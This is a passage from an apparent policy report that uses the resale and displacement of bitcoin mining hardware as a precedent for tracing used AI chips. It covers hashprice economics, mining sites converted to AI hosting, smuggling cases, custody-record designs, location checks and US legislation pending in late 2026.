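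In a separate question, firms could choose several ways of dealing with old machines. Most chose resale, reuse or donation, but 24.2% had a recycling programme, 25.8% were still considering one, and 3.2% had no plan. Between 29 and 47 firms answered each of these questions, and all the answers describe intentions or general practice. Cambridge Judge Business School notes that its estimate of 2.3 kilotonnes of waste for 2024 is far below those in peer-reviewed studies, and attributes the gap to the reuse that firms reported. If firms overstated reuse, the estimate is too low.

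The machines that IREN unplugged in 2026 were also almost twice as efficient as the average in the surveyed fleets, which was 28.2 joules per terahash. IREN wanted their power for AI hosting, whereas the surveyed firms were presumably retiring machines that were less efficient than their average. The survey did not ask why owners retired particular machines, although its report lists the reuse of data centre space as one possible reason.

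#### Which machines were worth buying

The fall in the hashprice left used machines with fewer potential buyers than at the end of 2024, when a 15 J/TH machine broke even at a power price of about $151/MWh. The table gives the break-even power prices at the June 2026 low and in mid-September, when the hashprice was about $38.

| Machine efficiency | Break-even power price, June 2026 | Break-even power price, September 2026 |
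|---|---|---|
| 15 J/TH | $77/MWh | $106/MWh |
| 30 J/TH | $38/MWh | $53/MWh |
| 45 J/TH | $26/MWh | $35/MWh |

Even in June, every firm in the Cambridge survey had electricity cheap enough to run IREN's old machines at a profit, counting only power costs. Machines like these should have found buyers. A 45 J/TH machine needed some of the cheapest power in the survey to do the same, and many of those removed from racks are probably scrap.

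#### What they were worth

In the second quarter of 2026, Core Scientific paid $41.9 million to cancel an order for about 15 EH/s of new machines from Proto, the mining hardware division of the payments company Block. The cancelled deal gives a hint about prices. Asianet Newsable quotes CoinShares as calling the machines the "most efficient mining hardware ever produced."

The fee works out to $2.80 per terahash, compared with $27 per terahash for an S21 Pro at the price Cambridge used. Core Scientific could have taken delivery of the machines and resold them, so it presumably expected to lose more than $2.80 per terahash that way. This would suggest a weak market even for the best hardware, although the company may simply have wanted to avoid the trouble of selling.

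Sellers of used machines also had to compete with new ones. Butterfill suggests that manufacturers were running unsold machines in their own facilities to keep up their chip orders with TSMC and Samsung. Bitdeer, which makes its own machines, increased its hashrate from 43.2 to 50.3 EH/s between two quarters while other listed miners were shrinking, though MARA also grew, from 51.9 to 55.5 EH/s.

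#### Where they could have gone

Paraguay, Ethiopia and Oman have entered the top ten mining countries. Butterfill attributes this partly to projects by listed companies, including HIVE's 300 megawatts in Paraguay and Bitdeer's 40 megawatts in Ethiopia. Cheap power makes these countries plausible destinations for used machines, but a rise in a country's hashrate doesn't show whether the machines are new or second-hand. Used machines are also likely to go to small sites next to gas wells or wind farms whose power nobody else can use. MARA has set up containers of about 10 megawatts at such sites. This model suits machines that can tolerate interruptions, but it doesn't work for AI.

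Network hashrate sets only loose limits on how many machines were put back into use elsewhere. It peaked at about 1,160 EH/s in October 2025 and fell to around 1,045 EH/s by the end of the year. It then averaged 1,066 EH/s in the first quarter of 2026 and 1,004 EH/s in the second, according to CryptoRank's *US Leads Mining Share as Global Bitcoin Hashrate Falls 5.8% Quarter-on-Quarter*. Butterfill had forecast 1,800 EH/s by the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely.

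Bitcoin's network hashrate in September was about 912 EH/s. At $77,000 per bitcoin, the 450 new coins mined each day were worth $34.7 million, and dividing that by the hashprice of $38 per petahash gives this figure. It supports the hashrate of about 920 EH/s in Asianet Newsable's account of a CoinShares report over the 750 EH/s in The Block's account of the same report. The 35 EH/s that listed miners still planned to switch off was therefore about 4% of the network.

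A 10% fall in the network's hashrate in the first half of the year is roughly 105 EH/s, nearly twice the 56 EH/s that the listed miners lost. Few of their machines may have restarted, while other miners shut down another 49 EH/s. Alternatively, buyers may have restarted all 56 EH/s and pushed out 105 EH/s of older, less efficient machines. The network would be the same size in both cases, but the nonce patterns that Coin Metrics uses to estimate each model's share could help tell them apart. A model that disappears from American fleets but keeps its share of the network's blocks must be running somewhere else.

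The freed racks may also hold ASICs that mine other coins. TheEnergyMag estimated that a machine for Zcash, a smaller cryptocurrency with a different mining puzzle, was earning about $586 per megawatt-hour, three times as much as the newest bitcoin machine. A little over a week earlier, it had earned more than $700.

### Who owns the AI chips on site

The price a host charges is a good clue to who owns the chips. TheEnergyMag found that miners acting as landlords mostly earned between $140 and $200 per megawatt-hour, while those selling cloud computing earned about $800 to $1,200. The higher prices cover the use of the chips, networking and software. Cloud operators also bear the risk that the chips sit idle or go out of date. Bitdeer had the highest revenue per megawatt-hour of the group, about $1,213, but its AI cloud business still cost more to run than it brought in.

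The same test works on contracts. Core Scientific expects more than $700 million a year from the 485 megawatts it was billing for, or about $165 per megawatt-hour, which is a price for renting out a facility without chips. Hut 8's River Bend lease comes to about $217 per megawatt-hour. If the Microsoft contract fills all 200 megawatts of IREN's expansion at Childress, it is worth about $1,100 per megawatt-hour, so it must include the chips.

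| Host | Who uses the chips | Who probably owns them |
|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | CoreWeave and its customers | CoreWeave, the tenant |
| IREN | Microsoft and other cloud customers | IREN, the host, with borrowed money |
| HIVE and Bitdeer | Cloud customers | The host |
| TeraWulf and Cipher | Fluidstack, Anthropic and others | The tenant, or a company that finances it |
| Hut 8 | Fluidstack and others | Not the host, but otherwise unclear |
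| Riot | AMD and Anthropic | Probably not the host |

Lenders complicate even the simple cases. If the chips serve as security, a lender could become their owner while the servers keep running, as NYDIG did with Greenidge's mining machines. IREN has raised $2.8 billion of what TheEnergyMag calls GPU debt, and CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion AI loan in the summer of 2026. The sums are much larger than in the mining boom. The 14 companies in TheEnergyMag's comparison spent $18.6 billion in a single quarter, some of it before any tenant had started to pay, and Daodu argues that this is why miners keep selling their bitcoin.

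Google has guaranteed Fluidstack's payments under the Cipher agreement, but that alone doesn't establish who will own the chips Fluidstack installs.

Hut 8's Texas site may involve the longest chain of companies. A September 2026 headline in TheEnergyMag links the site to Nvidia through a $35 billion deal between Anthropic and Lambda, which rents out GPUs. Presumably Anthropic would use the computing power, Lambda would sell it and Hut 8 would supply the building. Nvidia could be the chips' maker, their owner, the tenant or all three. An investigator who asked Hut 8 who owned a particular server might get the name of a tenant that was itself renting the server.

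Anthropic also has deals with TeraWulf and Riot, so one user's computing could be spread over at least three former miners' sites, with a different owner of the chips at each. At IREN, by contrast, one company owns the chips and 15 customers have contracts. A list of sites would give an inspector each site's address, landlord and power capacity in megawatts. But Core Scientific houses chips it doesn't own, and Hut 8's Louisiana site will have no chips until early 2027.

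The list would also go out of date as the chips at each site changed, even if the list's entries stayed the same. IREN had more than 10,900 Nvidia GPUs in March 2026, and its quarterly AI revenue was more than ten times higher by September than at the end of 2025. Microsoft's contract lasts five years, while the buildings' leases run for 12 to 15. A tenant may replace its chips two or three times during such a lease, and the old ones will leave the site each time, while its address, owner and power supply stay the same.

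## Which lessons carry over to AI chips

Former mining sites will become a source of used AI chips as their tenants upgrade. The history of mining hardware is a good guide to where those chips will go only if AI servers resemble graphics cards or bitcoin ASICs in the features that affect who buys them and how they are shipped.

### Price, power, weight and support

The table compares a used graphics card, a recent bitcoin machine and a server with eight AI chips. The server's price covers only the chips, at the $40,000 each assumed in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The server's power and weight are roughly those of Nvidia's DGX H100, and all the weights are approximate.

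| | Used RTX 3080 | Antminer S21 Pro | Eight-chip AI server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $609 (eBay, September 2022) | $6,318 (new) | About $320,000 |
| Power draw | 0.32 kW | 3.5 kW | About 10 kW |
| Weight | 1.4 kg | 15 kg | 130 kg |
| Value per kilogram | $435 | $420 | $2,460 |
| Possible buyers | Anyone with a desktop computer | Miners with cheap power | Organisations with strong power connections, cooling and skilled staff |
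| Need for the maker's software and support | Free drivers | Low, since other firmware works | High: drivers, updates and spare parts |
| Limits on export | Few, apart from sanctioned countries | Few, though importers may owe tariffs | American licence for many destinations, including some resales abroad |

A single AI chip is worth far more per kilogram than the whole server. CNAS estimated that shipping one within a continent costs $50, about 0.1% of the chip's price. The same $50 would be 8% of the price of an RTX 3080.

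Owners of AI servers depend on the manufacturer more than owners of bitcoin machines do. Most of the hashrate in the Cambridge survey ran on firmware that didn't come from the machine's manufacturer, but AI chips need the manufacturer's drivers. The chips also break. CNAS estimated that about 5% of them fail each year in heavy use. This rough figure assumes that modern chips fall as far short of their rated lifetime as the chips in one older supercomputer did. If it is right, an eight-chip server has a one in three chance of losing at least one chip within a year. The owner of a smuggled server can't send a broken chip back without revealing its serial number, so a manufacturer that logged every repair would learn where some of its chips had gone.

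The law also treats AI chips differently from used graphics cards. Under American rules, an exporter may need a licence to send an AI chip abroad, and a later owner may need one to re-export it to another country or transfer it to a new user in the same country. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) notes that the government doesn't presume approval for any of these applications. On paper, then, many resales of AI chips abroad already need permission, whereas nobody needed permission to sell a used graphics card to a gamer in another city.

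However, the rules on which sales are legal can change quickly. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. An inspector who found an H200 in Shanghai would have to check its licence to know whether anyone had broken the law.

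### One server against 525 graphics cards

At the prices in the table, the chips in one AI server are worth the same as 525 used RTX 3080s, which would weigh about 735 kilograms and draw 168 kilowatts. Neither price is from 2026, and the number of cards depends on both. If a used RTX 3080 sells for $300, the server's chips are worth about 1,070 cards, or about 530 if the chips have also lost half their value. Plausible prices give a number between several hundred and a little over a thousand.

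The cost of tracing depends on the number of items. CNAS estimated that an inspection would cost $200, which covers mailing the chip to an American government office, lending the owner a replacement and paying staff to check it. That is 0.5% of the price of a $40,000 chip and a third of the price of an RTX 3080. Inspecting all eight chips in a server would cost $1,600, while inspecting 525 graphics cards would cost $105,000. If each entry in a register took $5 of a clerk's time, recording the server's chips would cost $40 and recording the cards would cost $2,625.

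Inspectors don't have to check everything, though. CNAS proposed drawing chips at random from a register and worked out how many checks would be needed to notice large-scale smuggling:

inspections = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − missing chips ÷ all chips)

Suppose owners abroad hold one million controlled chips and 10,000 have gone missing. A randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being where it should be. The chance that 229 randomly chosen chips are all in place is about 10%, so inspectors who check that many have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. Repeating this every six months takes about 460 inspections a year.

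The 10,000 missing chips are worth $400 million, as much as about 657,000 RTX 3080s. If that many cards had vanished from a fleet of 20 million, then by the same formula 69 inspections would give the same confidence, because a larger share of the fleet would be missing. Random checks would have been affordable for mining cards too. The obstacle would have been compiling a register of 20 million cards, many of which miners bought over the counter with cash.

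The CNAS scheme would require owners to report chips that they resell, destroy or lose, but a smuggler could report a diverted chip as broken. If 5% of a million chips fail every year, the register would receive about 50,000 reports of broken chips, five times the number of missing chips the inspections are meant to detect. Inspectors would have to see the broken chips as well.

CNAS also suggested exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips, as long as they remain a small part of the market. Eight chips make up one server, worth $320,000. Russia's register of miners has a similar gap for private individuals who run only a couple of machines.

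### Whether there will be a market for used AI chips

The main argument against the mining precedent is that very few organisations can use an old AI server. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, makes this argument in *AI Chip Lifespans*. When people questioned whether AI chips stay useful for the five or six years companies assume in their accounts, Nvidia replied that older chips find new buyers. Kshirsagar thinks this resale market is too thin to support the assumed values.

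He argues that the firms that might buy older chips are a small market next to Nvidia's data-centre sales, which were more than $115 billion a year when he wrote. Many businesses rent AI computing from cloud companies and don't need their own servers. New generations of chips arrive every 12 to 18 months and do more work for the same electricity, so a data centre with a fixed power supply earns more by replacing its old chips with new ones than by buying used ones. He adds that buyers of used chips also need power, cooling, networking and expertise, and that the firms that have these are mostly the ones with old chips to sell.

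Kshirsagar also cites rental prices. The rate for an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, fell from over $8 an hour to $2.10 in December 2025, when the older A100 rented for $1.35. He concludes that these prices cover little more than running costs.

That seems too pessimistic. An H100's share of a ten-kilowatt server is about 1.3 kilowatts. Core Scientific charges CoreWeave rent of about 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, with electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, space and power for one H100 cost about 34 cents an hour. Staff, networking and repairs would have to cost five times as much as space and power to use up the rest of the $2.10 hourly rental price. Before those other costs, an owner would have kept about $15,000 per chip per year by renting it out around the clock, or about $6,000 by renting it out half the time. Somebody with spare racks would have paid a good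 price for such a chip.

Kshirsagar's point about who the buyers are holds up better. After the Merge, miners could sell to millions of gamers, and nobody could have tracked them all. If AI servers mostly pass between a few dozen cloud companies, a register needs only a few dozen honest participants, each with lawyers, lenders and auditors who would notice false entries.

But bitcoin ASICs also had a narrow market, since only other miners wanted them, and that did not make them easy to trace. Bit Digital alone sold 11,608 machines in 2021 to buyers it never named.

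A single AI server does not need a purpose-built data centre. It draws about as much power as three Antminer S21 Pro bitcoin miners. Somebody who can hide a bitcoin farm in a forest could probably run a few air-cooled AI servers there, although the network connection might be poor. A large cluster is much harder to hide. CNAS estimated that developing a leading model took thousands or tens of thousands of chips, and 10,000 chips in eight-chip servers would draw nearly 13 megawatts before cooling.

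A weak resale market could encourage smuggling. If American cloud companies offer little for old chips while Chinese firms that can't import them legally offer more, smugglers can profit from the difference. When China cracked down on bitcoin mining in 2021, owners who moved their machines abroad had little reason to hide where they were going. Everyone who sells restricted AI chips along a smuggling route to China has a reason to hide the destination, because the chips can't legally be sent there.

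### AI chips that reached China

In 2023 there was little evidence of AI chip smuggling into China. CNAS cited reports from Shenzhen of small underground markets and a video of someone with four H100s. It thought that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would most likely enter China that year, and that an organised effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands a year. Its simulations ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands, and the top of that range was about 4% of the AI chips it expected the world to make in 2025. CNAS warned that these estimates rested on many subjective judgements.

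Criminal cases have since made the higher figures more believable.

- In November 2025 the U.S. Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals over chips allegedly smuggled through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.
- In March 2026 it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. This is probably the case in Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), which reports the indictment of a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.
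- By the time the Senate passed a bill on the subject in May 2026, reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each, according to a senator's office cited in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

At $40,000 a chip, eight deals of $100 million would buy 20,000 chips, and $2 billion would buy 50,000. The actual numbers would be lower if the sums include whole servers or a black-market premium, and the Justice Department still has to prove its charges. Even so, the alleged conspiracy of March 2026 alone could have moved as many chips as CNAS thought all smugglers might move in a year.

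Nvidia long denied that smugglers were getting its most advanced chips into China. In October 2026 it called the known diversion insignificant beside the computing capacity China already had. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." The two statements are compatible, because 50,000 smuggled chips would be few next to the 880,000 that the Commerce Department was willing to let China buy.

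The best-documented dispute over particular hardware concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Huang said that Nvidia had looked into shipments to Megaspeed, and that servers often stay boxed at data centres for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. "We got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes," he said, according to AP's *Jensen Huang concedes that Nvidia chips have been smuggled*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the Commerce Department did not add the company to its Entity List, which restricts access to American goods, until 23 November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed had smuggled chips.

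Bit Digital's crated machines posed the same problem in 2021. An unplugged machine doesn't use power, earn money or connect to anything, so an inspector has to open the crate to check it.

These cases are evidence that AI chips get diverted, but they are weak evidence about resale. Megaspeed's boxed servers were new, and the Super Micro case involves a manufacturer. No comparable case has come to light involving chips that a cloud company used for three years and then sold. Today's smugglers mostly seem to get new chips, whereas used mining hardware is a precedent for the resale of used AI chips, which has barely begun.

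Some Chinese companies rent time on servers in countries such as Malaysia instead of moving chips. The chips stay with their registered owner at their registered address, so even a perfect custody record would contain nothing suspicious. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this kind of access.

### Three kinds of record, tested on mining

American proposals for tracking AI chips rely on one or more of three kinds of record. The first is the manufacturer's sales ledger, which lists who bought each chip and where it went. CNAS proposed the second, a register that owners must update whenever a chip changes hands. The third is proof of location, which the chip itself would regularly provide.

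A location check that times a chip's replies could avoid the main weakness of the Cambridge mining map, which relied on internet addresses that miners could disguise. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a key that only it holds, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within five milliseconds, the chip is less than 500 kilometres away and can't be in China. Routing the reply through a relay abroad only adds delay, so it can make a chip seem farther away but never closer. The method fails if someone extracts the key or the chip is offline.

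The table applies the three designs to the four displacements of mining hardware, assuming the record covered every machine and most owners obeyed the rules.

| Episode | Manufacturer's sales ledger | Reports of every transfer | Location checks by the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's crackdown, 2021 | **Shown:** first buyers and their Chinese delivery addresses. **Missed:** every later sale and shipment. | **Shown:** who bought the machines that Bit Digital sold. **Missed:** machines that moved abroad with the same owner, and secret sales to covert miners. | **Shown:** which machines restarted abroad and which never left China. **Missed:** machines in crates, and the names of new owners. |
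| Sanctions on BitRiver, 2022 | **Shown:** the broker or customer who paid. **Missed:** the Siberian host. | **Shown:** the handover to the host, if the rules counted hosting as a transfer. **Missed:** who ran the machines after the broker cut ties. | **Shown:** that the machines were still running in Siberia. **Missed:** who owned them and who kept the bitcoin. |
| The Merge, 2022 | **Shown:** distributors and a few large miners. **Missed:** cash buyers in shops, and all resales. | **Shown:** sales by companies and dealers. **Missed:** most sales between private individuals. | **Shown:** the country of each card still in use. **Missed:** whether it had moved from a miner to a gamer nearby. |
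| Conversion of bitcoin sites to AI, since 2023 | **Shown:** which company first bought the removed machines. **Missed:** where they went next. | **Shown:** who bought them. **Missed:** machines that the owner stored or moved to another of its sites. | **Shown:** which machines restarted, and where. **Missed:** the difference between storage and scrap. |

The ledger is least useful in all four episodes, because each began after the first sale. It would be even less useful for AI chips. A bitcoin machine usually goes straight from its manufacturer to a miner, while an AI chip often goes from Nvidia to a server maker, then to a distributor and then to a data centre. Huang told senators that the smuggled computers came from "our customers' customers' customer". If the charges in the Super Micro case are true, the diversion involved someone at one of the first companies in that chain.

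Transfer reports supply the names that location checks lack. They also cover servers in a warehouse, which can't answer a location check but still have an owner who must account for them. Location checks help when a seller files no report, because the seller can't easily hide that the chip has moved. With both, investigators would have all five fields of a custody record for any chip that is switched on. Reports alone depend on owners' honesty, and Russia's experience with its register suggests that many owners would not take part without inspections and serious penalties.

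The number of owners matters as much as the method. Transfer reports would have worked much better for the bitcoin machines that a few listed companies are now unplugging than for the millions of graphics cards sold around the Merge. AI servers are closer to the bitcoin machines in this respect, as long as they remain whole. Splitting up a server and selling its eight chips to eight buyers creates the same problem as the graphics cards did, on a smaller scale.

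Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool, and that it would visit customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, while CoreWeave alone was running 250,000 at the end of 2024.

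### American proposals in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, no American law required AI chips to be traceable after their first sale. The main proposal was still the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The Senate text would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on exported chips.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 26 March 2026 is looser. Its security measures could include site inspections, legal declarations by the companies or location trackers, according to the CBO. An amendment to the defence bill that the U.S. House considered in June would have the government first assess which measures are reliable. If Commerce chose declarations alone, the result would be little more than signed sales records.

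The manufacturers' position on location checks is unclear. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," and never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Its decision in November to require its own tracking tool abroad suggests that Foster is right about the technology. In September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, had found that signals from the chip would also be the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un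 congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

The CBO expects the bill to add ten people to the Commerce Department's export control bureau and cost $12 million between 2026 and 2031. The CNAS inspection programme needed 33 staff and about $11 million every year. The bill's budget would therefore pay for writing rules and processing licences, but leave little for physical inspections. In 2021 the bureau carried out only about 1,000 checks on buyers of all controlled goods.

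The CBO also assumes that companies in the supply chain would have the requested information "readily available". That is reasonable for a first sale, but Huang's testimony suggests that the manufacturer may have no information to provide after a resale.

Supporters hope to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The House passed its version of the defence bill by 219 to 206 on 22 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate's version had passed only in committee by October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. In late November, negotiators were working on a joint text.

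Political support for chip restrictions grew that month, after The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive close to Jensen Huang, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Jensen Huang has said he doesn't believe she was a spy. The leaders of both parties in the House backed adding restrictions to the final bill. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reported that John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, thought new limits were highly likely. Brendan Steinhauser, an advocate who runs an AI safety campaign group, told Marketplace there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. His estimate covers several bills.

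| Proposal | What it would do | What it would add to a custody record |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require security measures on exported AI chips, possibly including location checks | Place and current user, if Commerce chooses to keep a record |
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress a say over exports and require licences for re-export and transfer within a country | A licence application at each legal transfer abroad |
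| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce regulate the rental of chips over the internet | Possibly the remote user, whom no custody record covers |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information | Nothing directly |

Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that the AI Overwatch Act cleared its House committee by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Lawmakers were still revising it in November. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward the people most likely to know where a machine is. In the mining episodes, those people were often a host's technicians, a broker or a shipping agent, and they had no reason to come forward.

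Any of these bills that doesn't become law by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

Foster plans to go further next year with a proposal that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, so the system could stop a diverted chip from working, while a location check can only reveal that it has been diverted. Bitmain's Antbleed function could have disabled bitcoin mining machines in the same way, and critics feared that someone might impersonate the server that controlled it. Chips that accept only cryptographically signed licences would largely prevent impersonation, but whoever issued the licences could still shut down data centres in other countries, and foreign buyers would have to decide whether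 to accept that.
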